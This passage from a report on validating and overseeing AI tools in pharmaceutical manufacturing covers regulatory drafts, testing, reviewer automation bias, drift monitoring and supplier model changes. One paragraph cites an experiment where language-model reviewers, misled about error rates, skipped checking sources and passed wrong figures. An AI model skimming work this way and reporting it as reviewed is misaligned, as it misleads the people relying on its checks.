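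If a model misses its pass mark, the draft calls for the failure to be "documented, investigated, and fully justified". It does not explicitly require the manufacturer to reject the model, and a determined company could read the wording as permission to explain the failure away. An inspector could then fairly ask why the company had set a pass mark at all. Whatever the decision, the company must keep the test data, the results and the access logs with its other GMP records.

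### What feature attribution can prove

For critical uses, the draft requires the system to record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP and LIME where they apply. Someone must review these features before the company approves the test results. The aim is to catch a model that gets the right answers by relying on the wrong features, such as the name of an operator who reports serious events more often than her colleagues.

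Attribution exposes such shortcuts well, but it cannot show that a grade is correct. The simple word-weighting classifier described earlier gives any record that contains "rejected" and "ingredient" an 18% probability of being critical. It gives the same probability to a report that reads "no rejected ingredient was used", and the attribution highlights the same two words. A reviewer who sees only those words will find them relevant, because "no" is not highlighted.

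These methods have other limits. When two words nearly always appear together, a model can put most of the weight on either, so how credit is split between them may mean little. LIME changes the text at random, so a second run can give a somewhat different explanation unless the analyst reuses the same random changes. Neither method can identify facts missing from the report. A list of influential words explains only the model's score, so "timer" raising the score is no evidence that the timer failed.

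Rerunning the model on edited records gives firmer evidence. Changing the operator's name should not affect the grade, while inserting "no" before "rejected ingredient" should lower the score. These tests cover only the edits someone thought to try.

### FDA's credibility framework

Draft Annex 22 sets out what a test must include. FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 focuses more on how much testing a model needs. Its framework has seven steps. FDA illustrates the first three with an example in which a manufacturer of an injectable drug sold in vials wants to use a camera and an AI model to check the fill level of every vial.

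1. Define the question. Do the vials meet the specification for fill volume?
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and what other evidence there is. The model judges images of every vial, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model alone does not determine release.
3. Assess the risk, which combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision. The consequence is high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. FDA rates the influence as low, because of the measured sample. High and low together make a medium risk.
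4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, with more stringent pass marks for higher risks.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The low rating for influence is debatable. Measuring a small sample will catch a machine that underfills every vial, but it will usually miss an isolated underfilled one, just as a sterility test usually misses an isolated contaminated one, so the model is nearly the only check for isolated faults. A manufacturer that copies this reasoning should ask which errors its other evidence would catch. By that standard, a specialist who grades deviations from the same text as the model does little to reduce the model's influence.

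The example ends at step 3, so it doesn't show how much testing a medium risk calls for. The guidance is more specific about reporting and says every performance figure should come with a confidence interval, the range of true values that the data reasonably support. This would stop a supplier from quoting "95%" alone based on 57 cases out of 60. If a person works with the model, the two should be tested together. Step 7 also offers alternatives to rejecting the model, including collecting more data, adding controls, changing the type of model, or reducing the model's influence by bringing in other evidence.

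The framework covers AI that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including decisions that manufacturers make to comply with GMP. It leaves out tools that only make internal work more efficient and have no effect on quality. It would probably cover a grading tool, but it would not cover a tool that corrects spelling in reports.

FDA had not finalised the guidance by July 2026, when Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as still pending. It is not binding, and would not be even in final form. The same month, Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported that FDA's drug centre had added a document on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing to its list for the year, though the centre does not have to keep to that list. Senior staff changes have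 made the timing harder to predict, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

In July 2025 the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering published the *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence*. GAMP stands for good automated manufacturing practice, the society's long-established approach to validating computer systems. The guide extends that approach to AI and covers a system from the first idea to retirement. It is most useful for the arrangements around a test, such as who is responsible for the data and what to ask of a supplier, which the EU draft covers only briefly. Because it is industry guidance rather than law, a manufacturer that follows it must still meet every GMP requirement.

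### Testing a language model

Although draft Annex 22's testing rules are optional for non-critical work, a factory that lets a language model draft investigation reports or search old deviations needs to know how often the model makes mistakes. When the output is two pages of text, counting correct and incorrect results is not enough.

Testers should run the same record several times, because the model's answer may change from one run to the next. FDA mentions such repeatability studies as a way to measure uncertainty. Ten runs can show that a model is erratic, but not that it is safe. If a model invents a test result in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once is only 18% in ten runs, and it takes 149 runs to reach 95%. Testers also need more cases, because repeated runs on one deviation show only how the model handles that deviation.

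The model's response to different wording also needs testing. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's note on AI in drug development, lists sensitivity to small changes in the input among the main threats to reliability. A tester can describe the mixer overrun in five ways, keeping the times and batch number the same, and compare the model's drafts. The drafts should give the same facts and proposed causes, even if their style differs. She can also change an important fact, such as 21 minutes to 12, and see whether the draft changes with it.

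Reviewers need a fixed list of questions for grading the drafts themselves: whether the times and quantities are right, whether the draft omits anything that affects the investigation, and whether it states a cause that nobody has established. Two people should grade each draft separately. Human investigators should write some of the drafts, without the reviewers knowing which, so that the factory can tell whether the tool is worse than its current process. The factory should report the share of drafts with a serious error, because a low error rate per sentence can hide how many drafts contain mistakes. If each of 40 statements in a draft has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, about a third of drafts will contain at least one mistake.

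The test should also cover links to old records. Software can catch fabricated references, which Crowell & Moring also warn about, but a person has to judge whether a real record supports the sentence that cites it. A draft might cite a real deviation for the claim that "retraining solved the problem" when the record shows only that retraining took place. The test should also include questions with no answer in the factory's records, to check whether the model reports that it found nothing.

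The manufacturer cannot inspect a language model's training text, so the practical way to keep the test data independent is to use deviations that the factory recorded after the supplier finished training the model. These deviations cannot have been in the training text, but the supplier has to disclose when training ended, and the factory has to wait for enough deviations to accumulate.

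## Making human review effective

Even a model that has passed its tests will make mistakes, and manufacturers that use it for decision support expect a person to catch them. A specialist's signature on a proposed grade is evidence that the grade is right only if she could have spotted and changed a wrong one.

### What a reviewer needs

The specialist has to know enough to grade the deviation without the model. A reviewer who has never worked in packing would probably miss the mix-up behind "leaflet count out by 4", just as the model did. The specialist also needs the source evidence, such as the batch record and the equipment log, because a summary that leaves out the decisive fact gives her no grounds to disagree with the model.

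The reviewer also needs enough time. If reading a record carefully takes ten minutes and her manager allows two, she can do little more than read the description and the proposed grade.

The specialist must also have the authority to disagree with the model. Her grade must stand unless someone who knows the process better overrules her in writing, and disagreeing must not count against her, even when a higher grade makes her department's closing times look worse. Software can discourage disagreement if it lets her accept the model's grade with one click but requires a written explanation for any change.

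Managers, rather than software developers, control most of these conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

### Each case, a sample or the whole system

Having a person approve each case suits decisions where one mistake can do serious harm, such as grading a deviation's severity. This takes more time than any other form of review. Reviewers also see only one output at a time, which is why nobody noticed the pattern across cases at Bhandari's packaging site.

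Reviewing a sample takes less time than reviewing every result, and it suits frequent errors with limited consequences. If a search tool leaves out an important old case in 2% of its results, a random sample of 100 results has an 87% chance of including at least one such omission. If the fault affects only one result in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch errors that are rare and serious.

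In the third arrangement, a named person watches the tool's overall results and can switch it off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls people who set a system's objectives and review its overall performance "over the loop". To be more than an observer, this person needs permission to stop the tool without asking production, a written rule for when to do so (two missed critical deviations in a quarter, for example), and enough staff to grade deviations by hand afterwards. They must also decide what to do about grades that specialists accepted before anyone noticed the tool was faulty.

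A factory can combine these arrangements. With a grading tool, for example, specialists would approve every grade, and a quality manager would look for patterns across sites, products and shifts.

### Less testing in exchange for a reviewer

Two clauses in draft Annex 22 cover models that inform a person's decision, and both apply "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". In that case, the description of the intended use should include the responsibility of the person deciding, whom the draft calls the operator. The company should monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. It may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly it has tested the model.

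Under the draft's wording, these duties apply when testing is reduced. ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a short summary of the draft, omits that condition, so the duties appear to apply whenever a model informs a person's decision. Monitoring reviewers is sensible even when testing has not been reduced.

Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online that a manufacturer may test the model less if it makes the reviewer a documented, monitored part of the process. He considers this harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

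Replacing some model testing with human review is sound only if the reviewer catches the errors that the model makes. Someone may be excellent at spotting wrong dates and still overlook a missing batch number. But a manufacturer that has barely tested its model doesn't know what errors to expect, so it cannot check whether its reviewers catch them.

Regulators are still working out how much review is enough. EMA's questions for the June 2026 workshop included what level and form of human oversight a generative tool still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether that oversight would ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability.

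### How many errors get past both

At setting A, the invented factory's triage tool misses three critical deviations a year. Suppose that it proposes "minor" for all three. A specialist who reads each record independently and catches 80% of these errors leaves 0.6 a year, or three every five years. One who is swayed by the word "minor" and catches only 40% leaves 1.8. The general formula is:

joint misses = model misses × reviewer's miss rate on those cases, given the model's answer

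That miss rate can differ greatly from the reviewer's overall miss rate. Suppose specialists working without a tool miss six of the 60 critical deviations, or 10%. Multiplying the model's three misses by 10% gives an expected 0.3 joint misses, but this assumes that those three cases are no harder for people than the others. The actual number could range from zero, if the specialists miss six different cases, to three, if the same vague wording causes both the specialists and the model to miss them. To measure the overlap, the factory has to compare the specialists and the model on the same records.

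Reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings. Most of setting A's flags are false, so reviewers are right to dismiss most of them. If they also dismiss 5% of the 57 correct flags, the factory misses another 2.9 critical deviations a year, more than either reviewer misses among the unflagged records. The table shows the total of both kinds of miss for the tested model and for a weaker one.

| | Missed per year with an independent reviewer | Missed per year with a swayed reviewer |
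|---|---|---|
| Model finds 57 of 60 critical deviations | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Model finds 48 of 60 critical deviations | 4.8 | 9.6 |

Without a tool, the specialists miss six. Reviewers who are swayed by the model still miss fewer than that with the better model, but they miss many more with the weaker one. A factory that hadn't tested its model thoroughly wouldn't know which of the two it had.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar division of work in the US food-assistance programme. When only flagged cases were reviewed, 21 jurisdictions reached their target if reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, and 17 did if reviewers corrected 60% of them. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised these numbers to 27 and 24. The reviewers' success rates are assumed, so the simulation shows how much the result depends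 on reviewers but doesn't measure how well real reviewers perform.

### How strongly a suggestion sways people

The swayed specialist's 40% is invented, but experts did about as badly in an experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category of cancer suspicion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The review reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so they probably overstate the harm.

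Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, compared assisted with unaided work. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing inaccurate AI advice. This figure is too low to use in the joint-miss formula because it is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right. The share must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right alone.

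General training in AI does not reliably protect people from being misled by its errors. In a randomised trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Physicians given suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

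Other studies have found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on work that matched their jobs. Three of the nine also tested experts on familiar work, and these found much weaker evidence of bias.

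People can also trust a tool too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered first and then saw advice that might contradict them. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. The experiment counted automation bias only when people acted on wrong advice, not when they overlooked problems the AI hadn't mentioned.

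A critical deviation that the model calls minor is more like an overlooked problem. The nearest parallel is older work on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect prompts from such software made readers miss cancers they had correctly identified without it.

People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on reviewing AI drafts, calls this the low-prevalence effect and cites work by Wolfe and colleagues from 2005. At setting A, three of the 1,555 unflagged records are critical, or one in 518. A specialist who reads all the unflagged records, about six a day, would come across a critical one roughly every four months.

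These findings are a better guide to the direction of the effect in a drug factory than to its size. Radiologists can see the whole image, while a quality specialist may have only six lines of text about a room she hasn't visited. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But the specialist is doing familiar work and can phone the operator, which should make her less dependent on the model. In the mammography test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a factory would tolerate. People may trust a tool more when it is nearly always right, and may then find its rare errors harder to notice.

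### Choosing safeguards

The table shows the estimated yearly cost of six safeguards at the invented factory. The estimates assume that reading a record without help takes ten minutes and checking a proposed grade takes five.

| Safeguard | Extra work per year | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist grades each record before seeing the model's grade | 167 hours | She changes a correct grade to match the model |
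| The screen shows evidence before the model's conclusion | 67 hours at two minutes a record, plus the cost of connecting systems | The decisive record is not connected |
| The specialist writes a reason for every grade | 33 hours at one minute a record | The reasons become stock phrases |
| A second person reads every unflagged record | 259 hours | The second reader relies on the first |
| Each reviewer has a daily limit | No extra reading, but possibly more staff | Records wait in a queue |
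| The factory inserts 50 known wrong outputs | 29 hours, mostly for preparation | Reviewers learn to recognise them |

Having the specialist grade each record before she sees the model's grade gives up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. It does not remove the model's influence either. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* answered first, and some still switched to wrong answers. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate. But grading first lets the software save the specialist's grades from before and after she sees the model's, so a manager can count how often she abandoned a correct grade. That count is impossible if she only saw the record with a suggestion attached.

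Showing the evidence first helps only if the specialist sees the original record, which for the mixer is the log with the 21 minutes in it, not the model's explanation for choosing "minor". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Hiding the grade until the specialist has read the log may work better than showing the grade with a warning. *Counting the Bandages* cites a test in which language models reviewed computer code, where removing misleading labels restored their ability to find faults and warning them about the labels did not. A test on language models is only weak evidence about people, but hiding a grade takes little effort.

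The factory should ask for a written reason whether the specialist accepts or changes a grade, because otherwise agreeing becomes the easy option. The reason should state a fact from the source record, such as "mixer log shows 21 minutes, limit is 15". A comment like "Agree with assessment" doesn't show that the specialist checked the record.

Second readers are valuable if they work independently. If each of two readers catches 80% of the model's three misses a year and their errors are unrelated, 0.12 misses a year remain. If the second reader sees the first one's signature and catches only 40% of what is left, 0.36 remain. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made people less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. The second reader should therefore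 not see the model's grade or the first reader's.

One reason to limit how many records a person reviews each day is that hurrying can make errors worse. In the pathology experiment, people under time pressure did not adopt wrong advice more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Once a reviewer reaches the daily limit, another qualified person should review the remaining records that day, so that preventing careless review doesn't create a backlog.

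A factory that can afford only one of the first four measures should probably have specialists grade before they see the model's output, at least for products where an error could do the most harm. This is expensive, but it keeps the specialists in practice and lets the factory measure how strongly the model's output influences them.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

In September 2025, participants at the Basel workshop proposed periodically giving reviewers outputs the company knows are wrong, to see whether they notice. Busse and colleagues describe this as a way to prevent over-reliance, but they report no results from using it.

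The invented factory would need something like this because its model misses too few critical deviations to test the reviewers. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 80% of the model's errors, they would have to catch all of 14 errors, or at least 28 of 30. At three real errors a year, it would take about five years to collect 14 errors and ten years to collect 30.

A sensible test of reviewers would mix old deviation records, each with a wrong proposed grade, in with the day's real ones. As soon as the specialist grades a test record, the software would tell her it was a test and show her the correct grade. The test records must stay out of the official deviation database, where they could hold up a real batch or distort the trends. Reviewers should know that the factory runs such tests, but not when. Managers should use the results to improve training and workloads.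 If they punish every miss, specialists may grade everything too high to protect themselves.

Reviewers will probably do better in the test than on ordinary days. With 50 planted errors among the unflagged records, one record in 30 is critical instead of one in 518, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted defects can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones. The best test cases are reports that the model actually misgraded, like the one about the leaflet count. Even with such cases, a catch rate of 80% in the test is better read as an upper estimate of the rate in routine work.

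### What a low override rate means

Reviewers override the model when they reject or change its output. The override rate alone doesn't show what share of the model's errors they catch. Suppose that specialists at the invented factory change 40 of the 2,000 proposed grades in a year, or 2%, and that all 40 changes are correct. They caught 80% of the model's errors if it was wrong 50 times, but only 10% if it was wrong 400 times.

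The factory can tell these cases apart by picking 200 of the accepted grades at random and having another specialist grade the same records without seeing the original grades. This check should find about one wrong grade if the model was wrong 50 times, and about 37 if it was wrong 400 times.

A random sample is much less useful for finding missed critical deviations. Even if the specialists had missed all three critical deviations that setting A leaves unflagged, a sample of 200 unflagged records would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The factory also has to use planted errors and later evidence, such as laboratory results and complaints about batches whose deviations the specialists graded minor.

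Logs can provide supporting evidence. Romero-Obon and colleagues recommend recording every decision, override and piece of feedback from the people who review AI output. A log could also show whether the specialist opened the batch record before accepting the grade, and how long she kept it open. But if managers reward long reading times, people will leave the record open without reading it.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, since people also reject correct advice. The factory should check overrides against the finished investigations and count raised and lowered severity grades separately, because a reviewer facing a quarter-end deadline may lower a correct "critical" to "major".

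Managers may see a low override rate as a reason to stop reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that stopping is justified after about 3/q checks of the same kind of task without finding an error, where q is the error rate below which skipping review would be acceptable. If the factory would accept one missed critical deviation in 1,000 unflagged records, it needs to check 3,000 of them without finding one, which is almost two years' worth of unflagged records. At setting A, reviewers would almost certainly find a missed critical deviation before then, since about one unflagged record in 518 is critical.

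### Training reviewers and keeping them skilled

Reviewers need training on the specific model they use. The specialists at the invented factory should know that the model's test results were weakest in packing, and they should read the two packing reports it missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible remedy for automation bias.

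*Counting the Bandages* illustrates how wrong expectations can weaken review, although its reviewers appear to have been language models. When the researchers told them that 3% of drafts contained errors and the true rate was 30%, they checked no sources in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true rate, they did some checking in every review. Wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of briefs under the false rate, compared with none under the true rate. By the experiment's own accounting, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to 135 minutes of later damage.

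Experience also offers some protection. It reduced the harm from wrong suggestions in the mammography test, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. A factory's current specialists learned by grading thousands of deviations themselves, but if the factory uses AI for years, their successors may only ever check proposed grades. They could be more easily swayed by wrong suggestions and less able to take over if the factory switches the tool off.

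A modest remedy is to have every specialist grade records one day a week without seeing the model's grades until she has finished. At the invented factory, this covers about 400 records a year and takes 33 extra hours. New specialists should grade all their records this way until they meet the standard the factory required before it had the tool. Unaided grading also gives early warning that experienced specialists are losing skill. If they start missing problems they would once have caught, the factory should increase the number of unaided days.

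## Keeping the system under control after launch

A static model stays the same after launch, but new machines, products and staff change the reports it receives, and suppliers change the software it runs on. The manufacturer therefore has to keep checking that the test results from before launch still apply.

According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the EU's current rules on computerised systems do not require drug makers to watch a model's inputs for drift. Draft Annex 22 would add that duty for critical uses. Under the draft, companies would also monitor the model's performance regularly, put the model under change control and detect unauthorised changes.

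Arif Azad, a director of engineering validation at Pfizer, gives a similar list in Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*. In his view, routine use begins only when a company has defined the model version, monitoring, exception handling and a plan for retiring the tool. He thinks teams often focus on whether a model works and underestimate drift and the supplier's responsibilities.

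### The routine

For each deviation that the triage tool reads, the invented factory logs:

- the text exactly as the model received it
- the version of the model, the fixed rules and the threshold
- the probabilities, the rules that applied and the proposed grade
- who saw the proposal, and when
- the specialist's grade and her reason for it
- any later change to the grade, with the evidence behind it

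The last item is the easiest to forget because a grade may change weeks later in a different system. Without it, nobody can count the critical deviations the tool missed.

PIC/S's draft revision of *Annex 11*, its rules on computerised systems, requires an audit trail, a secure automatic log of who changed what, when and why. The requirement covers what users do by hand, so the factory has to make sure the software also logs the model's output.

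The table shows what staff at the invented factory check. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Check | Who and how often | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum of the model file | Software, daily | Any difference | Switch off the tool |
| Flagged records, normally about 37 a month | System owner, monthly | Fewer than 21 or more than 53 | Look for changed inputs or a software fault |
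| Records with unfamiliar words or equipment codes, normally about 17 a month | System owner, monthly | More than 28 | Test the model on new cases |
| Unflagged records whose grade someone later raised to critical | Quality manager, monthly | Four in 12 months | Retest the model |
| Critical deviations that both the tool and the specialist missed | Head of quality, as they occur | Two in a quarter | Switch off the tool |
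| Grades by site, product and shift | Quality manager, quarterly | One group differs for no known reason | Regrade a sample by hand |

A check like the quarterly one exposed the fault at Bhandari's packaging site, which many companies' periodic reviews would probably have missed. *Draft Annex 11 Section 14*, a practitioner's blog post, describes reviews that confirm little except that the system is still running. That is one person's impression, but Australia's medicines regulator, TGA (2025), also lists missing periodic reviews among the common problems with computerised systems. Under the PIC/S draft, a review would have to cover the combined effect of several changes, since a new form, a new product and a software patch may each look harmless alone.

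When the tool is off, specialists grade from the source records. Each record then takes ten minutes instead of five, which adds 40 minutes a day for the factory's eight daily reports, or a little over three hours in a working week. The fixed rules can keep running separately. *Annex 11 Computerised systems*, in a version since replaced, linked the time allowed for starting a backup arrangement to how urgently people might need it. For triage, that means starting the backup the same day, because a report may concern a batch that is about to ship.

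### When the reports change

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, that can make the model perform worse. Ordinary factory events cause it. A new tablet press shows fault codes, and operators start writing "F17" where they used to write "broken punch". A new foil supplier brings a new defect, and the word "delamination" appears for the first time. A revised form splits the description into two boxes, but the software still sends the model only the first.

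One simple test counts the reports that contain a word or equipment code absent from the training data. Suppose that 10% of the invented factory's reports did so when the model passed its test. With 167 reports a month, the expected number is about 17, and the standard deviation is:

√(167 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3.9

An alarm line three standard deviations above the average is therefore at about 28. If the new press pushes the count to 35, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Draft Annex 22 calls for measures of input drift but does not prescribe a specific one, so a manufacturer could use this test if it can justify the choice.

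An alarm doesn't prove that the model has become worse. For example, an operator who writes "F17, punch broken" adds an unfamiliar code but removes no information. The factory has to test the model on new reports from that press to find out whether it has become worse. The count also misses some changes, such as the revised form, which introduces no unfamiliar words. Tracking the average length of the text the model receives would catch that change.

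The factory can often act before the first odd report arrives, because engineering knows about a new press months ahead. Draft Annex 22 requires the company to assess whether any change to the model, the system or the process calls for a retest, and to justify any decision not to retest. A simple way to meet this requirement is to ask on every change form whether any model uses data from the equipment, material or document being changed.

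### The same report with a different right answer

Input tests cannot detect a change in what a report means. Suppose the hypothetical factory buys an ingredient from a new supplier, and the new material absorbs moisture much faster. Operators still write "drum lid found loose, closed it". This was a minor deviation with the old material, but with the new one, six such events a year spoil the drug badly enough to be critical.

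A model's sensitivity can fall even when the reports use the same words and are as long as before, and the model gives the same grades. For example, if the model still finds 57 critical deviations but there are now 66 instead of 60, its sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 86%. A new product or a revised definition of "critical" could cause this. To detect it, someone has to compare the model's grades with correct ones, which are scarcest for records that nobody investigates.

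### Looking for missed critical deviations

At setting A, the triage tool leaves 1,555 deviations a year unflagged, three of them critical. In a random audit, a second specialist rereads 10% of the unflagged records, about 156 a year, without seeing any earlier grade. Even if she recognises every critical deviation in her sample, she will find only 0.3 a year on average.

If the tool's sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%, it misses nine critical deviations a year instead of three. The audit finds an average of 0.9 of those nine, and has about a 41% chance of finding none. Finding one isn't strong evidence of a fall either, since the audit would find at least one in about 26% of years even if sensitivity had stayed at 95%. If the factory waits for two finds in a year before it acts, it has only a 23% chance of noticing the fall in any given year, and would wait more than four years on average.

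The table compares this audit with four alternatives. It assumes that misses arrive independently, that a targeted audit covers the 10% of records that contain half of the misses, and that other evidence eventually exposes half of all misses. If the tool is working properly, each trigger would give a false alarm in 3–7% of years.

| Method | Hours per year | Misses found at 95% sensitivity | Misses found at 85% | Trigger | Chance of noticing the fall within a year |
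|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread a random 10% of unflagged records | 26 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 23% |
| Reread every unflagged record | 259 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 79% |
| Reread a targeted 10% | 26 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 66% |
| Give the model 60 new critical test cases | 30 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 82% |
| Track grades that someone later raised | A few | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 66% |

Even reviewers who reread everything would miss the fall about one year in five, because with only 60 critical deviations the count varies too much by chance.

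A targeted audit concentrates on records where a miss is most likely, such as those that scored just below the threshold, contain unfamiliar words, come from areas where the model did badly in testing, or involve batches that later failed a laboratory test or drew a complaint. It gives far more information per hour than a random audit, but only if people guess correctly where the misses are. It also can't measure the tool's overall sensitivity, because the sample is deliberately unrepresentative.

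Inserted test cases do best in the table, but the cases have to be new. A static, deterministic model will give the same answers to last year's test set for ever, so repeating that test can reveal a change in the software but never drift. Experts therefore have to write cases that reflect the factory as it is now, with the new press and the new form. The 82% assumes that those cases are as hard as real ones, which is optimistic, and no one would write a loose-lid case without knowing that the new ingredient absorbs moisture. (These cases test the model, unlike the planted errors that test reviewers.)

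Tracking the grades that someone later raised takes almost no effort. Whenever a deviation is regraded as critical, whether by a specialist or because of an investigation, a laboratory result or a complaint, the software checks whether the tool had flagged it. But the count depends on people correcting the tool. If specialists become careless, they will raise fewer grades, and the chart will seem to improve even though the system is getting worse.

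A sensible plan would be to track raised grades continuously, run a targeted audit every month, and test the model on new cases once a year and after any major change. A smaller random audit is still worth doing because it can find unexpected kinds of error, and it also works for common mistakes. If 5% of unflagged records are major deviations graded minor, rereading 156 records will find about eight of them, and a doubling to 16 would stand out.

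### How a model can learn its predecessor's mistakes

The factory will eventually want to retrain the model, and the obvious training data are the grades recorded since launch, which specialists gave after seeing the model's proposals. If the model wrongly graded a packing mix-up as minor and the specialist agreed, the next model will learn that mix-ups are minor. Specialists will then see the same wrong proposal from the new model, with more past grades that appear to support it.

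The invented numbers show how well this can hide a decline. At 85% sensitivity, the tool flags 51 of 60 critical deviations and misses nine. If specialists swayed by the tool correct 40% of those misses, the database records about 55 critical deviations and leaves about five as minor. Measured against the database, the tool found 51 of 55, or 93%. If specialists had accepted every proposal, the database would contain only the 51 critical deviations the tool flagged, and its apparent sensitivity would be 100%.

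Even five wrong labels in 2,000 can matter, because they are unlikely to be spread evenly. If all five are packing mix-ups, and packing has only ten critical deviations a year, the next model will be trained on wrong labels for half of that area's critical examples.

The best protection is to keep collecting grades that the model did not influence. The specialists' weekly day of unaided grading gives the factory about 400 such grades a year, though only about 12 will be for critical records. A panel can add more by regrading the audit samples and every record on which the tool's grade differed from a specialist's. Grades based on a laboratory result or a finished investigation are also fairly free of the model's influence, unless the investigation was brief because the model had graded the event as minor.

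The database should record whether a specialist assigned each grade independently or accepted the model's suggestion. Developers should test a new model only on the independent grades, because a test on accepted ones would favor a model that agrees with the old one. The factory should also keep its records from before launch, which contain the specialists' mistakes but not the model's.

### When a supplier changes the model

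A factory that trains its own classifier decides when to replace it, but the supplier of a hosted language model makes that decision for its customers. Scilife, a software vendor, gives the example of a camera system that has inspected vials reliably for a year until a routine update replaces the detection model. The screen may look the same, but the manufacturer never validated the new model. The same can happen to a tool that drafts investigations or searches old deviations.

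These tools are still subject to the general rules, even though the draft bans language models in critical uses. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which is still in force, applies to every computerised system used in GMP work. TGA lists unvalidated software updates and missing test documents as common problems, particularly where a company relies on its supplier's validation package.

The first protection is to use a dated version of the model, since the general name that many suppliers also offer always points to the newest version. The factory should also ask what else the supplier can change, such as hidden instructions, content filters or the embedding model used for search. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so if the supplier replaces that model, the software has to convert every old deviation into a vector again.

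A fixed version lasts only until the supplier retires it, so the notice period matters. The invented factory keeps a standing test set of 100 closed deviations. When a new version arrives, two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every draft, or 50 hours in total. The change takes 12 weeks: one to run the test, three to grade it alongside other work, two to revise the instructions, four to repeat the test, and two for approval and training. With less than three months' notice, the factory may have to choose between an untested model and none. It also needs the old version to stay available throughout, so that reviewers can compare the two without knowing which is which.

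The standing test set will show a large decline between versions, but not a small one. If the old version made serious errors in four of 100 drafts and the new one in ten, the difference could still be due to chance. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on the factory's records. Otherwise, a later model may have been trained on the test set.

The PIC/S draft would require a contract with a service provider to cover the release of new versions and the customer's chance to test them first, the conditions for audits, support during inspections, and an exit strategy that leaves the customer in control of its data. A single tablet factory may struggle to get audit rights from one of the largest AI companies. The draft allows "a thorough assessment" instead of an audit, depending on the risk. How much a supplier must reveal about a hosted model is unsettled, and EMA put that question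 to experts for its June 2026 workshop.

The exit plan should specify what the factory will do if the model becomes unavailable. The factory could switch to a second model that it has already tested, run a downloaded model on its own servers, or return to writing and searching by hand. Whichever it chooses, it should keep the instructions, the test set and all past outputs in its own systems.

Even when a company keeps a version fixed, the draft expects it to install security patches promptly, and immediately for some critical weaknesses. This is easy to reconcile with change control for the static classifier. After each patch, the factory reruns 200 stored reports, and every output should match the old one exactly.

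### When the tool was wrong

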